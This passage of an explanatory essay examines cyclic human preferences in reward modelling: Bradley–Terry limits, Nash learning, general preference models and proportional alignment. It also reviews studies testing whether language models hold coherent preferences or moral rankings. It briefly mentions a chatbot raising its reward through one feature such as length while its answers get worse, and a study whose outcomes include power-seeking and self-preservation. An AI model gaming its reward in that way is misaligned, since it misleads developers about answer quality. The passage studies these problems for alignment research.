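Suppose, for example, that three raters rank the answers and all rankings are equally likely. Any three answers then have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Thirty answers can be divided into ten separate sets of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or 43%. With 300 answers, it is over 99%.

But this theorem is only about whether any cycle exists. In the same case, the expected share of sets of three answers that form a cycle is 1 in 18, whether there are 30 answers or 300. Majority preferences can therefore contain a cycle and still be transitive in about 94% of these sets.

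Independent random rankings also describe people judging answers poorly. Liu and colleagues call the assumption that all rankings are equally likely strong and often unrealistic, and *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) notes that real preferences can differ from it considerably. The Luce model allows some answers to be better than others, but it leaves out any shared structure in how people disagree. Suppose raters care only about length, and each likes an answer less the further it is from her ideal length. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such people, majority preference never forms a cycle, however many options there are.

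Real data contain fewer cycles than the theorem might suggest. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) examines 354 sets of majority preferences from a public data library, on subjects including films, sushi, motor races and elections. Of these, 294 (83%) contained no cycles.

Xing measured the cyclic part of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. After dropping ties and pairs with few votes, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. The cyclic share was 4.2%. Chance alone produces some cycles, so he simulated votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model and got an average share of 2.5%, with only one simulation in twenty above 3.5%. The excess is probably real, but it is small. On the Arena votes, the best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after correcting for noise. In the example with three groups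 of raters, they lose 0.082 bits, 24 times the uncorrected Arena loss.

These figures concern whole chatbots, judged by many people on many requests, so they don't show how often people's preferences among answers to one request form a cycle. The evidence also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

Most feedback data can't settle the question, because finding a majority cycle among three answers to the same request requires several raters for each of the three pairs. With only two answers, no cycle is possible. Even *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), which collected 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, tested transitivity in language models acting as judges and not in the human raters.

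### The case for one score per answer

A model that can't represent cycles is useful when the cycles are mistakes. Suppose all raters agree that A is better than B and B better than C, but each label has a 25% chance of being wrong. If the developer collects one label per pair, the three labels will form a cycle 19% of the time. A model that treated each pair separately would learn these cycles, whereas a reward model scores each answer using all the comparisons that involve it.

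*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives some idea of how much label noise the method can tolerate. Random errors made 33.6% of 300,000 training labels wrong, yet performance followed the same trend as with perfect labels, only slightly less closely. But the Bradley–Terry formula itself generated those errors, so the test provides little evidence about raters who systematically disagree.

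Using scores also requires less data. A thousand answers have only a thousand scores but form 499,500 pairs, most of which raters will never see. A reward model can still predict preferences for those pairs by comparing scores. A preference model that doesn't give each answer a single score needs some other assumption to do this.

Finally, with a finite set of answers, at least one answer always has the highest score, which gives a developer training a chatbot by reinforcement learning a definite target. But when raters' preferences form a cycle that includes every answer, for each answer there is another that most raters prefer.

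This last advantage can be misleading. In theory, RLHF multiplies the chatbot's original probability of giving each answer by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's score and τ is the strength of the penalty for changing the chatbot, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a perfect cycle gives all the answers equal scores, their relative probabilities don't change, which seems a reasonable response to evenly split raters. But with a limited number of labels, the scores will come out slightly unequal. If one answer is ahead by 0.1 and τ is 0.02, its probability relative to the others grows by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. The chatbot then gives that answer nearly every time because of an accident in the sample, even though two thirds of raters prefer a particular one of the others to it.

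How much this matters depends on the kind of request. *Skywork-Reward-V2* defends the Bradley–Terry model as a "smooth surrogate" for preferences that are partly intransitive. It places most cycles among near-ties, matters of taste and conflicts between groups of raters, and classifies about 75% of its comparisons as objective. A cycle among near-ties does little harm, but a cycle in answers to a coding problem or a factual question usually means someone made a mistake.

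The constraint does more harm when groups of raters firmly disagree, as they may about a political question. The harm could grow if the reward model is also used to edit preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes training a reward model on labels that people had checked, then using it to help decide which other labels to keep and which to reverse. This can correct errors, but a model that can't represent a cycle may also treat a real disagreement as an error and remove it from the data. Later users of the data would then see preferences that are more orderly than the raters' own.

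Differences that raters easily overlook are a problem even for objective questions. When raters split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious mistake that few raters noticed. Xing proved that which of these is true can't be determined from the choices alone, so switching to a reward model that allows cycles wouldn't be enough. Raters would need more time or help, or the developer would need other evidence, such as how long raters took to decide.

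Requiring a reward model's preferences to be transitive seems to lower its scores on standard tests only slightly. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a cyclic part to a reward model built on a small language model and reported a gain of 1.23% on RewardBench 2, which tests how well such models pick the better answer. But an average over many kinds of request can hide a larger loss on the few where raters are deeply divided.

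## Preference models that allow cycles

A preference model can represent a cycle if it scores pairs of answers rather than single answers. But the developer still has to decide what a chatbot should say when every answer loses to some other answer.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* by looking for the best mixture of answers. They first trained a preference model that reads a request and two answers, and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first answer. The model can start as a language model prompted to pick the better answer, and then learn from human comparisons.

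They then look for a policy that no other policy beats. A policy is a set of probabilities for giving each possible answer. To compare two policies, draw an answer from each and ask which one people would prefer. The best policy is

π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′),

which means that its worst result against any opponent is as good as possible. If two players both use π*, neither can do better by switching, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. With finitely many answers, such a policy always exists, and it wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls it a von Neumann winner.

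Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with 0.7, and C beats A with 0.8. The equilibrium gives A with probability 1/3, B with 1/2 and C with 1/6. No opponent can beat this mixture, because each answer wins exactly half the time against it:

| Opponent's answer | Against A (1/3) | Against B (1/2) | Against C (1/6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
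| C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When three answers form a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, measured as the winner's success rate minus 50%. If B beats C 70% of the time, C beats A 80% of the time, and A beats B 60% of the time, the margins are 20, 30 and 10 points, so A, B and C get probabilities in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives a different result. A wins 40% of its comparisons, and B and C each win 55%, so the model ties B and C for first place. A chatbot trained only to maximize this reward would never give A. It could give either B or C, since both earn the same reward, even though 70% of people prefer B to C. If it gave each of them half the time, a chatbot that always gave B would beat it 60% of the time.

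These probabilities can't come from people who all have transitive rankings, because 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.2 is 1.1 and the triangle inequality allows at most 1. They could come from a population in which 20% of people rank the answers A-B-C, 40% rank them B-C-A, 30% rank them C-A-B, and 10% prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle.

The equilibrium can also make an answer less likely when more people prefer it. If 90% of people, instead of 80%, preferred C to A, the ratio would become 2 : 4 : 1, and C's probability would fall from 1/6 to 1/7. B, which beats C, would gain instead. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this failure, which it calls a violation of monotonicity, among the faults of Nash learning. Choosing the answer with the best average doesn't have this fault.

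A chatbot has too many possible answers for anyone to calculate the equilibrium directly. Munos and colleagues instead have the chatbot and an opponent each write an answer, and reward the chatbot with the estimated probability that people prefer its answer. In one version, the opponent blends the chatbot's current probabilities with those it had before training. When there are few enough probabilities to list in a table, this version provably converges to the equilibrium of a game that also penalizes departures from the original chatbot.

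One of their two further reasons for using a preference model is that, with enough data, its comparison of two answers hardly depends on which other answers were in the training data, unlike a reward model's. In the earlier example with three colors, the equilibrium is blue with or without green, although red may still be the better choice.

The other reason is that the equilibrium can change gradually as the mix of raters changes. Suppose 30% of people prefer Y to X, 35% prefer X to Z, and 35% prefer Z to Y, and everyone chooses at random in the other two pairs. Reward training without a penalty always gives X, while the equilibrium gives X 35% of the time, Y 35% and Z 30%. If the first group grew to slightly more than a third, reward training would switch entirely to Y, but the equilibrium would barely change. But this advantage depends on the cycle. As Kim and colleagues point out, when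 51% of people prefer one of two answers, both methods always give that answer, and both switch completely to the other if support drops to 49%.

### An arrow for each answer

A model that compares answers in pairs needs a lot of compute when there are many answers, because it has to process every pair, whereas a reward model processes each answer only once. The result may also depend on which answer comes first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the general preference model, which avoids both problems by giving each answer a list of numbers, called an embedding.

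In the simplest version, the list has two numbers, which we can draw as an arrow on a page. If answer i has the arrow (xᵢ, yᵢ) and answer j has (xⱼ, yⱼ), the score for i over j is

s(i, j) = xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ.

The model turns this score into a probability with the same S-shaped curve that Bradley–Terry applies to a difference in rewards. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry. The score also equals the product of the arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from i to j, measured anticlockwise. So i beats j whenever j's arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from i's.

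Three arrows of length 1, pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, can represent A, B and C. B is 120° anticlockwise from A, C from B, and A from C. Each score is sin 120° = 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about 70% of the time. If the lengths can vary, the arrows (1, 0), (0, 0.41) and (−2.09, −1.39) give the probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in the example above.

Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every arrow has the form (r, 1), where r is the answer's reward. The score is then rᵢ − rⱼ. These arrows all end on one horizontal line above the starting point, so they fit within half a turn and can't form a cycle.

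More complicated patterns need several planes, each with its own arrows. The model adds up the planes' scores, weighting each plane according to the request. Zhang and colleagues proved that with enough planes, the model can reproduce any set of pairwise scores. On comparisons they built to be cyclic, their model was almost always right, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. The test shows that the model can learn cycles, but not that ordinary feedback contains many.

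The formula is much older than language models. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who in the early 1980s generalized von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Fishburn replaced the difference between the expected utilities of two lotteries, p and q, with a function φ(p, q) that changes sign when the lotteries swap places and averages over the outcomes of each:

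φ(p, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢqⱼφ(i, j).

The function can be positive for A over B, B over C, and C over A, but with finitely many outcomes there is always some lottery that the person likes at least as much as any other. Fishburn also studied such lotteries as a voting rule, called maximal lotteries, and Kim and colleagues identify Nash learning with that rule.

### Splitting the order from the cycle

A single plane of arrows can't represent four answers if three of them form a cycle and the fourth beats all three. An arrow beats only those within the half turn ahead of it, and the three arrows in the cycle spread over more than half a turn, so no arrow can beat all of them. Huang and colleagues proved that more planes make this pattern possible, but that for any fixed number of planes there is some cycle in which no other answer can beat every member.

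They therefore give each answer both a reward and an arrow:

s(i, j) = rᵢ − rⱼ + (score from the arrows).

The combined model has a built-in version of the split that HodgeRank performs on data. An excellent answer can get a high enough reward to beat every answer in a cycle, regardless of their arrows. In a test with three cyclic answers and one that beat them all, models first reached 75% accuracy by learning which answer was best while guessing on the three pairs within the cycle. They then learned the cycle and approached 100%. The combined model finished the first stage sooner than the general preference model and ended with higher accuracy.

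The gain on RewardBench 2 mentioned earlier came from models that Huang and colleagues trained on an ordinary set of comparisons. The fuller results were:

| Preference model | Built on Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Built on Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General preference model, better of two sizes | 56.40 | 70.08 |
| Combined model | 57.63 | 70.95 |
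| Combined model, arrows' weight not adjusted to the request | 56.49 | 70.55 |

The combined model beats Bradley–Terry by 1.7 points with Gemma and 0.9 with Llama. But the test has known right answers, so a model that gives each answer one score could in principle get a perfect result. Representing cycles can therefore help only indirectly, for example by stopping cyclic training data from distorting the rewards. Most of the gain with Gemma disappears if the arrows' weight can't change with the request. In a larger version built on Llama, removing that feature raised the score from 70.67 to 71.04, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

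Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows may also represent some of the transitive order. Cycles are fully separated from that order only if the arrows average to zero. In one trained model, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), which is more than half the length of a single arrow. An answer's average arrow score against all the others then varies from answer to answer, which amounts to a second reward.

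They also used the combined model to train chatbots, changing the weight of each part on a schedule. In round t, the rewards have weight 1 + 1/√t and the arrows have weight 1 − 1/√t. With Gemma as the preference model, the chatbot reached a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, compared with 40.9% for one trained on Bradley–Terry scores. But the arrows have no weight in the first round, and only 0.42 in the third, when the rewards have 1.58. The schedule, which works by reducing the weight of the cyclic part, accounted for about three points of the improvement.

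### A larger gain, and what could explain it

Umer and colleagues report a much bigger improvement. For each request, their chatbot writes eight answers, and a general preference model with three planes compares every pair. The method averages each answer's scores in each plane, rescales the averages so that all planes vary equally, and combines them. It then trains the chatbot to favor the answers with the highest totals. If the differences between answers start to concentrate in one plane, a controller reduces that plane's weight and strengthens the penalty for differing from the original chatbot. This should make it harder for the chatbot to raise its reward through one feature, such as length, while its answers get worse in other ways.

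They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares the chatbot's answers with its own and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers:

| Training method | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Same type of training, Bradley–Terry rewards | 41.92% |
| New method, one plane | 44.21% |
| New method, two planes | 51.86% |
| New method, three planes | 56.51% |
| Three planes, rescaled together instead of separately | 52.34% |
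| Three planes, no controller | about 52.8% |

The full method beats Bradley–Terry by 14.6 points, but the version with one plane, which can already represent a cycle, beats it by only 2.3. Most of the gain comes from adding planes, and about four points of it disappear if the planes aren't rescaled separately or the controller is off. Extra planes can represent more complicated cycles, but they can also represent several aspects of quality. Umer and colleagues suggest that their planes roughly separate helpfulness from verbosity, accuracy from fluency, and safety from directness.

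The way the chatbot learns also makes cycles an unlikely explanation. Each answer in a group of eight gets a single score, as it would with a reward model. If three answers formed an evenly balanced cycle, their average scores would all be zero. A cycle can still affect training, because an answer's average score changes as the chatbot's other answers change, but the experiment doesn't measure that effect.

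Simply replacing Bradley–Terry with a general preference model lowered the length-controlled win rate. With SPPO, an earlier training method, and preference models of 8 billion parameters, it fell from 42.55% to 39.45%. With GPO, which Zhang and colleagues designed for their model, it fell from 40.37% to 38.98%. The uncorrected win rates rose in both cases, but so did the average answer length, from 1,969 to 3,249 with GPO.

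Researchers could test whether allowing cycles helps by training three ordinary rewards, rescaling them separately and using the same controller. None of the five methods that Umer and colleagues compared with their own does this. If three ordinary rewards did as well as their method, the gain would come from having several scores, not from allowing cycles.

### Moving from one answer to a better one

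Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash learning is pessimistic, because it prepares the chatbot for the worst possible opponent. A user who asks for a recipe isn't trying to beat the chatbot. They propose starting with one answer, replacing it with another that people tend to prefer, and repeating. The probability of moving from x to y is proportional to

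exp(U(x, y)) × (the original chatbot's probability of giving y),

where U(x, y) is larger the more people prefer y to x. This is a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the present state. After enough steps, the probability of each answer stops changing, even if the chain keeps going round a cycle.

If separate scores for x and y can reproduce U exactly, the chain settles after one step, and the result is the same as ordinary reward training. The guarantee on how fast the chain settles gets weaker as the part of U that such scores can't reproduce gets larger. When that part is small, the Markov chain and Nash learning make nearly the same correction to the result of reward training, and two steps of the chain capture most of that correction.

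The methods can be close even when the cycle is strong. Take the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 again. Suppose the three answers start out equally likely, U is the log odds, and the penalty for straying from the original chatbot has a strength of 1:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Nash learning | 25% | 41% | 34% |
| Markov chain | 27% | 39% | 34% |

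The methods produce similar results because the penalty keeps them all close to the starting probabilities. Without it, Nash learning would produce the earlier probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and reward training would never produce A. So how much a developer gains by allowing cycles depends partly on how strongly training pushes the chatbot away from its original behavior.

Koriyama and Liang's approach can also improve an answer while someone is using the chatbot. Suppose three equal groups of users rank three answers so that the majority preferences form a cycle, and a user keeps asking until she gets her favorite. If the chatbot draws at random each time, she needs three answers on average. If it always moves to the answer that most people prefer to the last one, she needs two. But she would also need two if the chatbot drew at random without repeating itself, which doesn't require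 a preference model. Koriyama and Liang's evidence is mainly mathematical, with a simulation of 20 options, so it is unknown how well the method works for real chatbots.

### When the equilibrium mixes answers

Liu and colleagues proved that, if no two answers are tied, the equilibrium always gives the same answer if and only if that answer beats every other. If no answer beats all the others, the equilibrium mixes at least three.

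A cycle alone is therefore not enough to produce a mixture. In one of their examples, the first answer beats the second with 51%, the second beats the third with 51%, and the third beats the first with 54%. A fourth answer beats these three with 53%, 52% and 51%. The equilibrium always gives the fourth answer, despite the cycle among the other three.

If raters rank answers independently and at random, the same assumption that made cycles almost certain, an answer that beats all others becomes very unlikely as the number of answers grows. With three raters, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers. But 83% of the 354 sets of majority preferences mentioned earlier had no cycle, so barring ties, the equilibrium in each of those would be a single option.

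These results also assume that the penalty for straying from the original chatbot is close to zero. With a larger penalty, reward training produces varied answers too.

### Giving each group its share

Liu and colleagues present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but the equilibrium doesn't choose answers in proportion to how many people favor them. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A-B-C, 35% rank them B-C-A, and 25% rank them C-A-B. The equilibrium gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, so the 25% group gets its favorite more often than the 35% group does. When only two answers are available, the equilibrium never gives the one the minority prefers, even if the minority is 49%.

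Kim and colleagues want the probability of each answer to reflect how many people rank it first, which they call population-proportional alignment. They can't work out that number from pairwise comparisons, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. But the comparisons do give an upper limit. Everyone who ranks B first prefers it to every other answer, so the share of people who rank B first can't be larger than the share who prefer B to its toughest rival. The method makes each answer's probability proportional to its limit.

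In the example, 60% prefer C to A, so at most 40% can rank A first. The limits for B and C are 35% and 25%. The three limits add up to 100%, so the method gives each group's favorite exactly that group's share. Usually the limits add up to more than 100%. If they added up to 125%, each group's favorite would still get at least 1/1.25, or 80%, of that group's share.

No method can both guarantee every group some representation and always choose an answer that beats all others. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers and 49% prefer the other, representing the minority means sometimes giving the second answer, which does not beat the first. Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a compromise between the two aims with a single setting.

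They tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often each method's recommendation beat a film drawn at random, and what fraction of its share the worst-represented group received:

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Worst-represented group's fraction of its share |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional method | 59.9% | 0.49 |

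Proportionality lowered the win rate by about 18 points. It also reduced how much a group could gain by misreporting its preferences. Misreporting raised the probability of the group's favorite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under reward training and 1.2 under Nash learning, but by less than 0.1 under a compromise setting of the new method.

The definition of a group is narrow because it uses only people's first choices. A film that everyone ranks second gets no guaranteed share, although it might be the best recommendation for someone whose tastes are unknown. Proportionality is also a poor aim for questions with a right answer. If a fifth of raters prefer an answer that contains a mistake, a chatbot shouldn't give that answer to a fifth of its users.

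### Whether to answer at random

Choosing an answer at random seems harmless when someone asks for a poem or a film to watch, and variety may be welcome. The case for it is weaker when someone asks for advice. A lottery can be a fair way to allocate something only one person can have, like the mother's treat for one of her two children, but a chatbot can give different answers to different people. If three equal groups of users each favor a different answer, a random choice among the three is right for a given user a third of the time. A chatbot that first asked the user what she cared about could be right nearly every time. When asking isn't practical, it could set out the main options and explain why people disagree about them.

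Random answers are also risky if some of them are dangerous. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out that Nash learning judges a policy only by its average win rate. A policy that usually gives excellent answers and occasionally a catastrophic one can have the same average as a policy that never does. A catastrophic answer with a probability of one in a thousand would still appear in about a thousand of every million conversations. In their alternative, each player's objective includes the spread of results as well as the average. They report that this improves safety without significantly reducing how often people prefer the answers. A developer could also exclude unacceptable answers before looking for an equilibrium among the rest.

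An agent that acts over several steps needs to draw once and keep to the result. Suppose it is planning a holiday for a family whose majority preferences among three cities form a cycle. If it drew a city separately for each booking, it might buy a flight to one and reserve a hotel in another. Treating the first draw as an intention in Bratman's sense would prevent this and also protect the agent from the money pump.

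## Whether language models have transitive preferences of their own

People who train a chatbot on human preferences don't know in advance what it will choose. Several research groups have given language models thousands of pairs of options to choose from and tested whether their choices fit a single ranking. One group found orderly preferences, which were more orderly in larger models. Others found that the choices often stop fitting a ranking when someone improves one option slightly or swaps the order in which the two options appear. One philosopher argues that no language model can have fully coherent preferences.

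All these studies force the model to choose, so they tell us little about completeness.

### A utility function for 510 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, then looked for a utility function that fit the choices. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) describes 510 outcomes in 30 categories, ranging from personal finances and world politics to power-seeking and self-preservation. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the choices were transitive, whether models valued lotteries at the average value of their prizes, and whether the rates at which models would trade one good for another were consistent with each other.

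They found that the models' choices were highly coherent, and more so in larger models. They concluded that language models develop value systems that nobody programmed into them, and that developers should study and control these values directly, as well as behavior.

A good fit of this kind isn't trivial, because one list of 510 numbers, one for each outcome, has to account for the choices among 129,795 pairs. But the list covers only those outcomes, so it doesn't show what a model would choose if one of them became a little better.

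### Making one option slightly better

Ajayi and colleagues tested this with outcomes from the same collection. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each outcome, which gave a ladder of seven steps with the original in the middle. GPT-5.5 checked whether each step was better than the last, and 100 ladders passed.

Suppose a model compares a bicycle with generators that range from barely working to excellent. It prefers a decent generator to the bicycle, and a better generator to the decent one. If it also prefers the bicycle to the better generator, its preferences form a cycle, and no utility function can represent them.

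The study compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements, running each comparison 20 times and swapping the layout in half of the trials. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement was one test, which a model passed if it never chose the ladder's option less often after an improvement. There were 3,000 tests per model, and models passed 59.5% of them on average.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
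|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one about 97% of the time. So when a model failed, its answers were usually inconsistent with each other, not just with the researchers' opinion of what counts as an improvement.

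The test is strict, because a single fall anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps up had an independent 8% chance of producing a fall, a model would pass about 60% of the time. A fall creates a cycle only if the rate drops from above 50% to below it. A model that chooses the decent generator over the bicycle 90% of the time, and the better generator over the bicycle 80% of the time, still prefers both to the bicycle. But even a small fall is evidence against a fitted utility function, because in a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry, a higher score always gives an option a better chance of being chosen.

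The test is also lenient, because a model passes if its rate stays level. A model that rejected all seven generators every time would get a perfect result. Rejecting them could be reasonable if the alternative were ending a famine, but the result would not show anything about how the model values generators. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, and its average curves were notably flat. If a model's rate stays near 50% while the option improves, the model may have a preferential gap, since such a gap can persist after a small improvement.

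A version of GLM-4.5 without any chatbot training had the lowest score, passing only 10.1% of the tests. A lack of ties may explain this. The researchers calculated its rates from the probabilities it gave to each answer, which are almost never exactly equal, so even a tiny fall counted against it. Its choices were still far from random, since seven random numbers would come out in rising order only once in 5,040 tries.

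Coherence didn't rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger Standard model both with and without reasoning, and a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters passed 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 Standard did with reasoning. This is some evidence against the prediction that more capable agents will be more coherent. But companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suspect that this training makes the small models more coherent, so comparing sizes can't isolate the effect of scale.

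Reasoning before answering helped five of the six models in the table and hurt GLM-4.5 Hybrid. For the three GPT-5.4 models, it also reduced the share of tests with a statistically clear upward trend by 9 to 12 percentage points. Some of their improvement may therefore come from flatter curves that passed because they were level. Flatter curves probably don't explain all of the improvement, because with reasoning on, the step number and the comparison statement together also better predicted choices the researchers had held back.

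Ajayi and colleagues also found large differences between topics. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the tests about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. The researchers suggest that the models reproduce real moral disagreement in their training text. That may be true, but the first figure comes from only four ladders and the second from only three.

### Seven kinds of wrongdoing

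A model might have coherent preferences about generators but no consistent order for its moral judgments. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. For example, a model might compare a woman throwing her cat across the room with an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did. Each act broke one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity.

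The researchers used six groups of seven stories, from more to less severe. The seven stories in a group form 21 pairs, and each model saw every pair in both layouts. Each model therefore made 12 sets of 21 choices, for a total of 60 sets across all the models. The models answered "1" or "2" without reasoning first. The researchers used the probability that the model gave to each label instead of asking the same question repeatedly.

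They tested each set in three ways. The first was weak stochastic transitivity, which here means that a single order agrees with the more probable answer in every pair. The second required a single order whose answer had a probability of at least 90% in every pair. The third, the mixture test, checked whether the probabilities could come from a model that draws a transitive ranking at random for each choice.

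| Model | One order | One order, at least 90% in every pair | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

The first column makes the choices look less consistent than they were, because a single cycle is enough for a set to fail. A model that chose at random in all 21 pairs would produce a transitive pattern only 0.24% of the time. In 15 of the 24 sets that failed, only one of the 35 possible groups of three principles formed a cycle. Over all 60 sets, Wasson and colleagues list 39 cycles among 2,100 groups of three, or about 2%, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

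The effect of layout is more worrying. In 26 of 30 comparisons between the two layouts, one for each model and group of stories, swapping the acts changed either the ranking or the cycles that prevented a ranking. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both layouts for three of the six groups of stories, DeepSeek for one, and the other three models for none.

Gemini's answers about the fifth group of stories show that a ranking can be transitive even when it mostly reflects where the options appear on the page. In one layout, Gemini ranked the violation of physical care worst and the violation of loyalty least bad, and in the other it reversed the two. Both rankings are transitive, but Gemini's choice changed in 20 of the 21 pairs. Because the acts had swapped places, Gemini must have favored the same position both times in those 20 pairs.

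### How averaging can create an order

Researchers often average a model's answers over several versions of a question. This can produce an order that none of the versions had. Here is an invented example with two sets of choices:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Second set | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | B over A, A over C, C over B |
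| Average | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 | A over B, B over C, A over C |

Each set contains a cycle and fails the mixture test. The cycles run in opposite directions, so averaging the two sets cancels them out, and the averages pass both the mixture test and the test for a single order.

Averaging can also create a cycle from two transitive sets. But if all the sets pass the mixture test, their average must pass too, because a mixture of mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings. Averaging therefore biases the results towards passing that test.

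When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the test for a single order and the test for a mixture. Those four models' orders were very similar, with physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini passed the mixture test on the averages, though it failed that test on each of the 12 sets. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged order didn't appear in any of the 12 sets. Wasson and colleagues say this is also true of GPT-5.2, but their detailed results show its averaged order in both layouts of the fourth group of stories.

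People had rated the physical-care stories as more severe than the loyalty stories in every group, so a model could put physical care first just because those acts were more severe, without giving more weight to the principle. These models could therefore produce similar orders without sharing a moral outlook.

Wasson and colleagues call the averaged order an artifact, but they averaged over both layouts and groups of stories. Averaging over layouts removes the effect of position, which nobody would count as a moral value. Averaging over groups of stories is harder to justify, because a model may reasonably rank one act of disloyalty as worse than one act of cruelty and reverse the order for another pair. Neither average describes what a user will get, since a user asks about particular acts in a particular layout.

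### Twelve models choose investments

Cycles seem to be rare when the options are simple. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments described by two numbers, the expected return and the standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. They averaged over the two layouts to remove the effect of position. When a model preferred one investment to a second and the second to a third, they checked whether it also preferred the first to the third.

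Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, always chose transitively. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 85.7%, and the other models were above 95%. Every model also chose the better investment when one had both a higher return and less risk.

The models were much worse at ignoring things that shouldn't matter. When the two investments were identical, nine of the 12 models strongly favored one position. Among the seven models whose internal scores the researchers could read, position never determined the choice when one investment was plainly better. It determined 14% of choices where a higher return came with more risk, and 42% where the two were about equally attractive. Adding a third investment worse than both often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

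Rewording the question mattered too. Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's attitude to risk with the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and a larger β means more dislike of risk. With the standard wording, Llama 3.1 8B had a β of 0.0091. When the same numbers appeared in a more compact format, its β was 0.00015, which is close to indifference to risk.

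Suppose a safe investment returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. With the first β, the safe investment is worth 4.8 and the risky one 0.9. With the second, they are worth 6.0 and 9.8, so the fitted preferences reverse. The model still passed more than 99% of the transitivity tests with either wording, so it had an order each time, but the order changed with the wording.

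Asking a model to explain its reasoning before it chooses can make it more sensitive to layout. When Buchanan and Foster tried this with four small models, the effect of position became stronger in all four and reversed direction in one. For Llama 3.1 8B, being in the favored position was worth roughly as much as 4.5 percentage points of expected return without an explanation, and about 14 with one. Ajayi and colleagues may have had better results because they mostly used models with a built-in reasoning mode, rather than ordinary models instructed to explain themselves.

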